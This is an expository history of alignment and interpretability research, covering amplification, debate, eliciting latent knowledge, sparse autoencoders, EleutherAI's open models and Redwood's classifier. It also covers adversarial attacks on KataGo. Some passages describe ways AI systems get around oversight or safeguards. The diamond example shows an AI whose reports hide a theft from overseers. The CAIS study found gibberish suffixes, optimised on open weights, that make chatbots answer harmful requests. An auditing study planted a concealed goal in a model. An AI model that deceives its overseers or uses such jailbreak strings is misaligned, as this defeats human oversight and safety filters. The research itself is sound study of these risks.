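Even a system with no hidden goals can mislead people who can't tell whether its work is good. Christiano proposed amplification to address this problem, in blog posts he wrote before joining OpenAI full-time. A person who can't answer a hard question breaks it into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. The assistant then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved assistant on harder questions. Each round is meant to make the system more capable while people check only small steps.

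Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the idea in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. The assistant learned to solve problems such as finding the shortest path through a network, but a program, instead of a human, broke each problem into easier questions. The experiment showed that the training could work if somebody knew how to divide the problem. Ought, an independent non-profit, studied how to divide problems in experiments with human participants and later moved to language models.

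Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thought the scheme would fail for a different reason. He argued that combining many copies of a safe assistant needn't produce a safe system, and that finding a safe way to combine them would be about as hard as the original problem. Any loss of reliability would also compound, so if each round kept 99% of it, 50 rounds would keep about 61%. Christiano hoped that extra checks in each round could stop errors from accumulating, but the toy problems were too simple to show which of them was right.

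OpenAI also produced the best-known alternative. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides who wins. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. They tested the idea on handwritten digits, using a judge program that could see only six pixels of each image. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two programs chose them to support rival answers.

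That judge was a fixed program without human weaknesses, and Kovařík and Carey's later analysis at FHI was mathematical, so neither showed how well people would judge. Better evidence came in 2024, when Akbir Khan and colleagues, based largely at University College London, published *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had language models argue about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote passages that software had checked against the story, so the result may not carry over to questions without a trusted text.

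After Christiano left OpenAI, his non-profit ARC described another approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal calculations may reflect the theft, but people watching the screen see nothing wrong. ARC asked how to train the AI to report what it knows. If people reward answers that look correct to them, the AI may instead learn to report what a human would believe.

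The report proposes many training methods and describes how each could fail. ARC, a non-profit, then offered prizes for new proposals and paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, but none of the proposals solved the problem. ARC had in effect hired outsiders to work on its agenda for a few weeks, a kind of influence that citations don't record.

Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, mostly at Berkeley, published an experimental approach a year later in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took yes-or-no questions and gave a model each question twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". They then trained a small program, called a probe, to read the model's internal numbers and give each version a probability of being true. They never told it which answers were correct. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the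 probabilities for "yes" and "no", the probe minimises

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when misleading prompts made a model answer wrongly, which suggested that a model's internal numbers could be more reliable than its answers.

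Features other than truth can also satisfy the formula, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each question. A probe can then give "yes" a probability of 1 after "banana" and 0 after "shed", do the reverse for "no", and score perfectly whichever answer is correct. In their experiments, probes often learned to detect the added word. They also proved that probes for arbitrary features can satisfy the formula equally well.

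Burns had expected that models might represent other things resembling truth, such as what most people believe, but he hoped there would be few enough for researchers to tell them apart. The DeepMind results weaken that hope for this method, though they don't show that models lack usable knowledge of what is true. The original accuracy figures still stand for ordinary questions, but they can't establish that the probe had found the model's knowledge, which was what mattered for ARC's problem.

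### What each setting supplied

Independent groups posed many of the problems. MIRI, with one author from FHI, set out the requirements for a corrigible agent, and MIRI also supported the work that defined inner alignment. ARC posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Berkeley researchers developed a model in which a machine has a positive reason to accept correction, and later ran the first widely discussed experiment on ARC's problem. OpenAI proposed debate and ran the first tests of amplification. DeepMind ran replications and published some of the most damaging criticism.

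The people who made these contributions moved between institutions, so totals by institution are misleading. Christiano worked on amplification as a blogger and at OpenAI before he posed ARC's problem. Hubinger took his interest in learned goals from MIRI to Anthropic. Burns left Berkeley for OpenAI, where he helped test whether a weak model's labels could bring out a stronger model's abilities. Mikulik helped write both *Risks from Learned Optimization* and DeepMind's criticism of Burns's probe.

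The theory's contribution is harder to judge. Machine-learning researchers already knew that image classifiers rely on accidental patterns, and someone might have moved the coin in CoinRun without reading about mesa-optimisers. But Langosco and colleagues took their questions, and some of their test designs, from people who had been writing about learned goals. No comparable experiment supports logical induction. Its proofs are the most complete of any work described here, but so far they have had the least effect on how people train or test AI systems.

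## Where interpretability methods came from

Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley trained a probe to detect, from a model's internal activations, whether a statement was true. Mechanistic interpretability aims more broadly to explain how a network reaches its answers, so that people could check its reasoning instead of judging it only by its output.

### Chris Olah's work at three companies

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Chris Olah and the people who worked with him at Google Brain, then OpenAI and then Anthropic. At Google Brain he co-wrote *Feature Visualization* (2017), which describes how to make pictures of what a given part of an image classifier responds to. The method starts from random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels to make a chosen neuron (one of the network's units) more active. Without other constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the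 neuron but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. Researchers therefore blur the image at each step, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only patterns that withstand small changes remain. According to Google Research's announcement, also called *Feature Visualization* (2017), the pictures showed the classifier detecting edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) traced this work to DeepDream, the Google software that produced psychedelic images in 2015. *Feature Visualization* credited the core idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal. The method therefore began at a university, and a lab later made its images convincing, perhaps more convincing than they should have been. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) came from Google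 DeepMind, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto. The team built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled real photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process the synthetic visualisations very differently from natural images.

At OpenAI, Olah and five colleagues published *Zoom In* (2020), which argued that people can read the connections between neurons as "circuits". In one example, a car detector takes its input from neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies, and responds most when the windows are above the wheels. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues worked out how neurons detect curves, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand and got similar behaviour. This was a demanding test, because a wrong explanation would probably have produced a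 network that didn't work. Both papers used the image classifier that Olah had studied at Google, which anyone could download.

After Anthropic started in 2021, Olah's team there turned to language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues, 2021) analyzed tiny models and described a mechanism called an induction head. If "Dr Okafor" has appeared in a text, an induction head looks back from the next "Dr" and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues (2022) then followed 34 models through training and found that these heads formed abruptly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. In small models, the researchers could remove the heads and measure how much worse the models became at this, but for the largest models their evidence was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

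### More features than neurons

Circuits are hard to interpret when one neuron responds to several different things. *Feature Visualization* had already shown a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and suggested that neurons might be the wrong units to study. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated one explanation, which they called superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron activity.

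Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, and gives them three arrows of length 1 on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart. When several features are active, the network stores the sum of their arrows. To read a feature back, it measures how far the sum points along that feature's arrow and sets any negative result to zero:

| Active features | Measurements for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
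|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly, two active features are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out if active together. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together on only 2.8% of inputs, so adding the third feature causes little error. If each is active 90% of the time, this rises to 97.2% of inputs and the scheme is useless.

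Elhage and colleagues also found that networks stored more features when the features were rarely active. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

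*Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledged that its central idea was not new. Earlier interpretability papers had speculated about superposition, and mathematicians had long studied how to recover a list of mostly zero values from a shorter list. The researchers claimed to have demonstrated superposition unambiguously, but in networks so simple that they considered it "very unclear" what would generalise to real ones. The work was not purely a lab product, since Martin Wattenberg of Harvard was a core contributor. Outside interpretability, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used a version of the toy model to explain why larger models perform better.

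### University work on the same questions

Wattenberg also worked on *Emergent World Representations* (2022), one of the best-known university studies of the period. Kenneth Li and colleagues, mostly at Harvard, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, giving it only lists of moves. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes trained on an untrained network. When the researchers altered those numbers to represent a different board, the model usually predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the board information to predict moves.

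Simple probes, which test for a single direction per feature, had done much worse. This was awkward for Anthropic, whose account of superposition assumes that features are directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, recalled that the result had put this hypothesis "in jeopardy" until Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, found another interpretation. The model recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Simple probes trained to detect this distinction could read the board.

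*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern and the Technion, examined where a language model stores facts. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL factual prompts, such as one about the location of the Space Needle. They scrambled the model's representation of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, then restored its internal states one at a time. Restoring a single state, in a middle layer at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. They also changed individual facts by editing the weights of one layer, and took this as support for their account of where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, later showed that the restoration results gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit. The editing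 method still works, but its success is weak evidence of where a fact is stored.

For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues, some at Berkeley and some independent, chose a task with a known answer. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. Its score for each possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ was approximately

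$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, while wrong answers put the waves out of phase. With only five values of $k$, this formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Few explanations of neural networks are as complete, but modular addition is far simpler than writing English.

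None of these three studies needed a frontier model. Li and Nanda each trained their own small networks, and Meng's group used a model that OpenAI had released.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition explains why neurons are hard to interpret, but it doesn't identify the directions a model uses. Neuroscientists had faced a similar problem. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the brain's visual system represents each scene with a few elements from a large set, and they developed methods for learning such a set, called a dictionary, from data.

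*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, 18 months before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. The team, which included Olshausen, came from Facebook, Berkeley and New York University. One element of their dictionary responded to "left" as a verb, as in "she left the house". A classifier using only that element distinguished the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (a standard accuracy measure) of 96.5, about the same as the 96.3 scored by a version of BERT specially trained to label parts of speech.

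A sparse autoencoder is a cheaper way of learning a dictionary. It is a small neural network that copies its input through a wide middle layer, in which each unit stands for one candidate feature. If $x$ is a list of numbers from inside a language model, the version in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, computes

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

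ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $c$ lists how active each feature is, $\hat{x}$ is the copy, and the rows of $M$ are the feature directions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by a constant, $\alpha$, which penalizes the autoencoder when it reconstructs an input using many features.

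The penalty also tends to make sparse autoencoders underestimate the strength of features. A LessWrong commenter gave the example of a one-feature autoencoder that has to reproduce the number 2, with a penalty equal to its output $g$. It minimises $(2-g)^2 + g$, so it outputs 1.5.

### Three reports in ten months

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, applied sparse autoencoders to superposition in *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions and found, to their slight surprise, that this simple method recovered the features they had put in. It was much less successful on a small six-layer language model. They had no list of the model's true features to check against, and the signs they had found useful on the artificial data looked too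 different in the model to interpret. They published the results anyway so that others could start work.

Cunningham and colleagues took up the idea in September 2023, under Sharkey's supervision, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October.

| Work | Language model | Main evidence that the features mean something | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | One feature separates two uses of "left" | Cited by both 2023 teams |
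| Conjecture | Own model, 6 layers | Recovery of known features in artificial data | Starting point for Cunningham's team and an influence on Anthropic's |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Two open Pythia models, 6 and 24 layers | Automated scores and edits to the model | ICLR 2024 paper |
| Bricken and colleagues | Own model, 1 layer | Human ratings, automated scores, edits and a second model | Scaled up to Claude 3 Sonnet |

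The independent team studied much larger language models than the lab did. According to *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by one of Cunningham's co-authors, Anthropic's model had only about 200,000 parameters outside its vocabulary tables, while the larger Pythia model used by the independent team had 300 million. Anthropic instead put more into training its autoencoder, using 8 billion examples compared with about 10 million for Cunningham's team. Each of the independent team's training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

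Cunningham and colleagues evaluated thousands of features with a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 generated a description of each feature's apparent meaning from text that activated it, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The correlation between predicted and real activity was the feature's score. Their features scored higher on average than neurons or directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The absolute scores were modest, and the first five features in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The team also showed, on a sentence-completion task from Redwood Research, that they could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than a standard alternative required.

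Anthropic's evaluation was more thorough. One author rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues also examined a few features closely. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text that activated one feature, and turning that feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated with the Arabic feature's at 0.91.

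Both dictionaries lost information. When Cunningham's team replaced one layer's activity with the autoencoder's copy, the small Pythia model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is split between, rose from 25 to 40. Anthropic's main dictionary preserved 79% of its layer's contribution to prediction. The two figures use different baselines, so they don't show which dictionary was better.

### Were the discoveries independent?

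The teams ran separate experiments, but they drew on some of the same sources and knew each other's work. Conjecture's post was a response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. In it, Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments, and tested an idea from one of his earlier papers in the appendix. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which was released with open code because Conjecture's was proprietary, reports that Bricken also reproduced the post's result on artificial data. In 2023 Cunningham's team thanked Adam Jermyn of Anthropic for feedback, and Anthropic thanked four of the five people on Cunningham's team.

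Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches, including them. Sharkey later guessed that his group's post had brought this line of research forward by "0.1 to 4 counterfactual months". The range is wide and he had an interest in the answer, but even four months is a modest gain.

Papers sometimes introduce small errors when they describe earlier work. Bricken and colleagues described Conjecture's language model as having one layer, when it had six. They also said that Yun's group had found fewer features than dimensions, whereas Yun and colleagues said their dictionary typically had more. The second disagreement may arise because one dictionary served all of BERT's layers, but it matters for credit, because having more features than dimensions is what makes a dictionary relevant to superposition.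 Anthropic's account also mentions a group that had used a sparse autoencoder before 2022 on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in simpler language systems.

The preprint lists Cunningham first and gives his affiliations as EleutherAI and MATS. The conference version lists the same people but puts Robert Huben first (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), and the preprint gives no institution for him. Counting by first author therefore credits either two independent organisations or none, depending on the version.

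Cunningham then joined Anthropic and co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a member of the original independent team, noted that the design was almost the same as the one both teams had used eight months earlier. The new element was scale, as Bricken and colleagues had predicted. They had calculated that a dictionary of a million features for a layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion parameters, and thought the field's progress might now depend on the kind of engineering that frontier labs do well.

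### What later work found

OpenAI soon trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released hundreds for its open Gemma models. Outside researchers could then test the method on models of a useful size, and many results were disappointing.

Two papers from 2025 raised doubts about whether the features belong to the model at all. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* found that features from networks with random weights got automated scores similar to those from trained networks. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023, shuffling their model's weights, and reached a more favourable conclusion. In the shuffled model they found many features for single words but could make little sense of the rest. They judged the features by reading them, so the two results are compatible if automated scores are too high for simple features. That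 would weaken Cunningham's evidence more than Anthropic's, because Anthropic also had human ratings. In the second paper, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starts and found that only about 30% of the features matched in one large dictionary. The match should have been much closer if the model had a single true list of features and the method recovered it.

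Sparse autoencoders did worse in practical tests. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), compared them with simpler probes on 113 classification datasets, including cases with little or unreliable data where they expected the autoencoders to do well, and found no consistent advantage. A Stanford group's *AxBench* (2025) found that prompting steered a model's behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda now led, tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, an ordinary probe did better than one built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

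Sparse autoencoders have done better at finding things nobody thought to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. These teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the experiment doesn't show that they needed the autoencoders. But researchers have to choose in advance what a probe detects, so a probe would have been little help to a team that didn't know the goal.

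Researchers are still working on the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), to which Cunningham contributed, reported better ways to train dictionaries, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) proposed another change to the training. Other researchers have moved to transcoders, which predict what a part of the model will output instead of copying its activity. The October survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates three questions that early enthusiasts conflated: whether the method recovers real features, whether people can interpret them, and whether they are useful. It cites applications from document retrieval to steering a model's refusals, as well as a paper on the method's theoretical limits.

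These findings make it matter less who was first, though they don't change the order of events. In May 2024, a compiler could reasonably have counted the sparse autoencoder among the main advances in alignment research and divided substantial credit for it among Conjecture, Cunningham's team and Anthropic. A year later, the same compiler would have given them less credit, and would have given some to the people at Stanford, MIT and DeepMind who found out where the method fails. Sharkey had partly anticipated this. In the comment where he estimated how much time his post had saved, he also wrote that sparse autoencoders probably don't learn the features that matter most to how a network functions.

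## Independent groups experimenting on open models, 2021–2023

Cunningham's team could study sparse autoencoders outside a lab because anyone could download the Pythia models they used. Researchers can read a downloaded model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. They can also check whether a component causes a behaviour by changing those numbers or the model's weights and seeing how the output changes. Customers of an online service such as OpenAI's usually saw only the output. To repeat part of a training run with one thing altered, researchers also need the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training, and few developers released all of these.

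### EleutherAI's models

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a chat server where volunteers hoped to build a public copy of GPT-3. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. The members wanted outsiders to be able to study such models, partly so that companies could not hide the dangers.

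EleutherAI's volunteers depended on companies for computing power. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, already had free use of Google's TPU chips through a programme for researchers. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave offered enough graphics processors (GPUs) to train a model the size of GPT-3. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, no money changed hands. The group promised to thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the model's weights and try to make a smaller version that would be cheaper to run.

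| Model | Released | Parameters | Main supplier of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Google |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave |
| Pythia | April 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | Stability AI |

EleutherAI thought of GPT-Neo as practice and left the finished weights on its hard drives for months before releasing them. It trained GPT-J on spare TPUs while a chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's GPUs.

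Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained the model described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* on 96 GPUs. They had the resources for only one attempt, so they estimated the training settings from small experiments and the values OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They found a mistake in their code too late to start again, though small tests suggested it did no harm. The group released the final weights and copies of the model saved every 1,000 training steps.

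Black and colleagues gave safety as a reason for the release, since some abilities appear only in large models and researchers without access to one can't study them. Black and colleagues accepted that the release might speed up work on capabilities, but thought the benefits were greater, and cited papers that earlier open models had made possible, including Meng's study of factual associations. They also argued that companies and governments were far more likely to do large-scale harm with a language model than a random individual was. That comparison understates the risk of open release, because published weights can't be recalled and are available to everyone, including the few people most determined to misuse them.

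Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the models in *Pythia* for experiments. They trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a large public collection of text, then trained all eight sizes again on a version with near-duplicates removed. They saved each of the 16 models 154 times: once before training, ten times in the first 512 steps and then every 1,000 steps. Within each set of eight, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, so text order can't explain a difference between a small model and a large one. The fixed order also lets researchers look up exactly what a model had been trained on when each copy was saved.

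Biderman and colleagues tested whether the wording of training text causes gender bias. They took copies of four of their Pythia models with 7% of training left, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished training the copies. Stereotyped answers on a test about occupations became less common at all four sizes, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model ended up favoring answers that went against the stereotypes. The researchers had to adapt the test, which wasn't designed for this kind of model. Still, the experiment gave stronger evidence than a comparison of two unrelated models, which would have differed in many other ways.

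They also tested their guess that a model memorises more of what it reads late in training. They gave the model 32 tokens from a training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. Memorised passages turned up at a nearly constant rate throughout training, so a developer can't protect private text by moving it to the beginning. Another group later used Pythia's saved copies in *Hidden Holes* (2024) to track how the geometry of a model's internal representations changes during training.

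Phang and colleagues reported that volunteers lost interest or delivered late, and that other researchers could publish ideas from EleutherAI's open discussions without giving credit. By early 2023 the group had decided that most people could not keep doing leading research on top of a full-time job, and it became a non-profit institute with more than twenty of its regular contributors working full-time.

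### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research used GPT-Neo in its first large project, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The team wanted to make one kind of failure extremely rare, as developers would have to do with an AI whose single mistake could be a catastrophe. They chose to prevent new injuries in fan fiction, because ordinary people can recognise injuries. Given three sentences of a story, GPT-Neo generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, rejected any sentence that seemed to describe or imply a new injury, and GPT-Neo then generated another.

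The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. They then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that fool a model and adding them to its training data. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. Later the contractors used a tool that suggested replacement words to make an injury look harmless to the classifier.

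| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary stories | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated injury rate after filtering | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Minutes to find a new failure without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Minutes to find a new failure with the tool | 13 | 26 |

Even before adversarial training, the classifier cut the share of sentences containing injuries about 800-fold, from 2.4% without a filter to about 0.003%. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, but it doubled the time an attacker needed to fool the classifier.

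Estimating the rate after filtering took some care. Suppose the classifier accepts 90% of sentences for calm scenes and 10% for battles. A test with one sentence for each of 100 calm scenes and 100 battles would leave 90 calm sentences and 10 battle sentences. If one of those 10 contained an injury, the rate would appear to be 1%. In use, however, the system keeps trying until it has an acceptable sentence for every prompt, so half its output is about battles and the true rate is 5%. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each accepted sentence $j$:

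$$\hat{F} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{a_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the sentence contains an injury and 0 otherwise, and $a_j$ is the share of sentences the classifier accepts for that prompt. In the example, each battle sentence gets a weight of 10 and each calm one about 1.11, which gives 10/200, or 5%. The real estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only two missed injuries. The 95% interval for the first classifier runs from zero to 0.007%.

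The first version of the paper reported that the word-replacement tool made one contractor ten times as fast. In a larger test for the final version, Ziegler and colleagues found that it made contractors only about one and a half times as fast.

The team later judged the project more harshly than it had in the paper. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal and that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to get the classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack.

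He also thought the task had been a poor choice, because a classifier that doesn't understand that a sentence describes an injury lacks ability, and a larger model might do better without teaching anyone much about alignment. He wanted future tasks in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe. The poor result didn't show that adversarial training fails, because the team could name several mistakes in how it had run the training.

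### Explaining a behaviour, and testing the explanation

Redwood's best-known interpretability result came from GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Given "When Ana and Tom reached the station, Tom handed a ticket to", the model should continue with "Ana". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained this behavior through 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "Tom", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

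Wang and colleagues tested the explanation against three standards by intervening on the heads. The 26 heads should do the task about as well as the whole model (faithfulness), include every head that matters (completeness), and include no unnecessary ones (minimality). The explanation did fairly well, but the tests exposed gaps. When the researchers disabled the name movers, for example, other heads took over their function, so the effect of removing a head can understate what it normally does. Later researchers found that some published circuits were larger than they needed to be. According to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, removing 20% of the connections in two circuits barely changed how well they matched the model.

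Redwood Research also proposed a general test for such explanations in *Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation implies that some activations could be swapped for others without changing the model's behaviour, so researchers can make the swaps and check whether the behaviour changes. Suppose someone claims that a component in a bracket-checking network only records whether a sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers replace that component's activations with ones from a different sequence that also has equal numbers. If the network's answers get worse, the component was recording something else too.

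Redwood scored an explanation by how much of the model's performance survived the swaps:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L$ is the model's average error, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the error when its answers are randomly reassigned to other inputs. If $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is 4.0, $L$ is 3.0 and the error after the swaps is 3.2, the explanation recovers 80% of the loss. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues complained that earlier work in the field had paid little attention to how well its explanations accounted for what models do.

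University researchers had been working on the same problem. According to a Stanford AI Lab post, a related method, causal abstraction, dates to experiments in 2020, two years before Redwood's posts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) later presented it as a theoretical foundation for the field, with causal scrubbing as one of the methods it covers. The Stanford post also notes that the lab's early methods could only test explanations researchers thought of, a limitation that Redwood's method shares.

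### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

FAR AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, looked for failures in KataGo, an open program that plays Go above the level of human champions. Adam Gleave of FAR AI, Tony Wang of MIT and colleagues, some of them at Berkeley, kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program to beat it. The second program could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, which required access to the weights.

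Their first attack got KataGo to pass too early under a scoring rule written for computers, and many Go players dismissed it as a technicality. In the next attack, which was harder to dismiss, the attacking program lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reported that this attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help.

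KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Gleave, Pelrine and others tested that defence, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three systems in most games, usually with another version of the ring. This is stronger evidence than Redwood's that adversarial training is difficult, because KataGo was a strong player and the rules of Go clearly determine who has won.

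### Conjecture and the Center for AI Safety

Leahy and Sid Black left EleutherAI to start Conjecture in 2022. The company did early work on sparse autoencoders and published a study in which Beren Millidge and Black split GPT-2's weight matrices into separate directions. Many of the directions corresponded to groups of related words, and finding the directions required only the weights.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, worked closely with universities. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues at the center, Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind, showed how to find strings of apparent gibberish that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The team used the weights of Vicuna, an open model, to calculate which changes to a string would make it more effective. The same strings often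 worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI had not released, though they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude. The success on OpenAI's models may be partly due to Vicuna's training on conversations with ChatGPT, which could have made the two unusually alike.

### The criticisms of 2023

In 2023 anonymous critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Redwood had produced too little for roughly $20 million in funding. They said its leaders had little experience in machine learning, its most experienced advisers, Christiano and Steinhardt, were only involved part-time, and it had changed its agenda several times. Redwood had grown to 15 researchers and then shrunk to 10, and about ten people had left.

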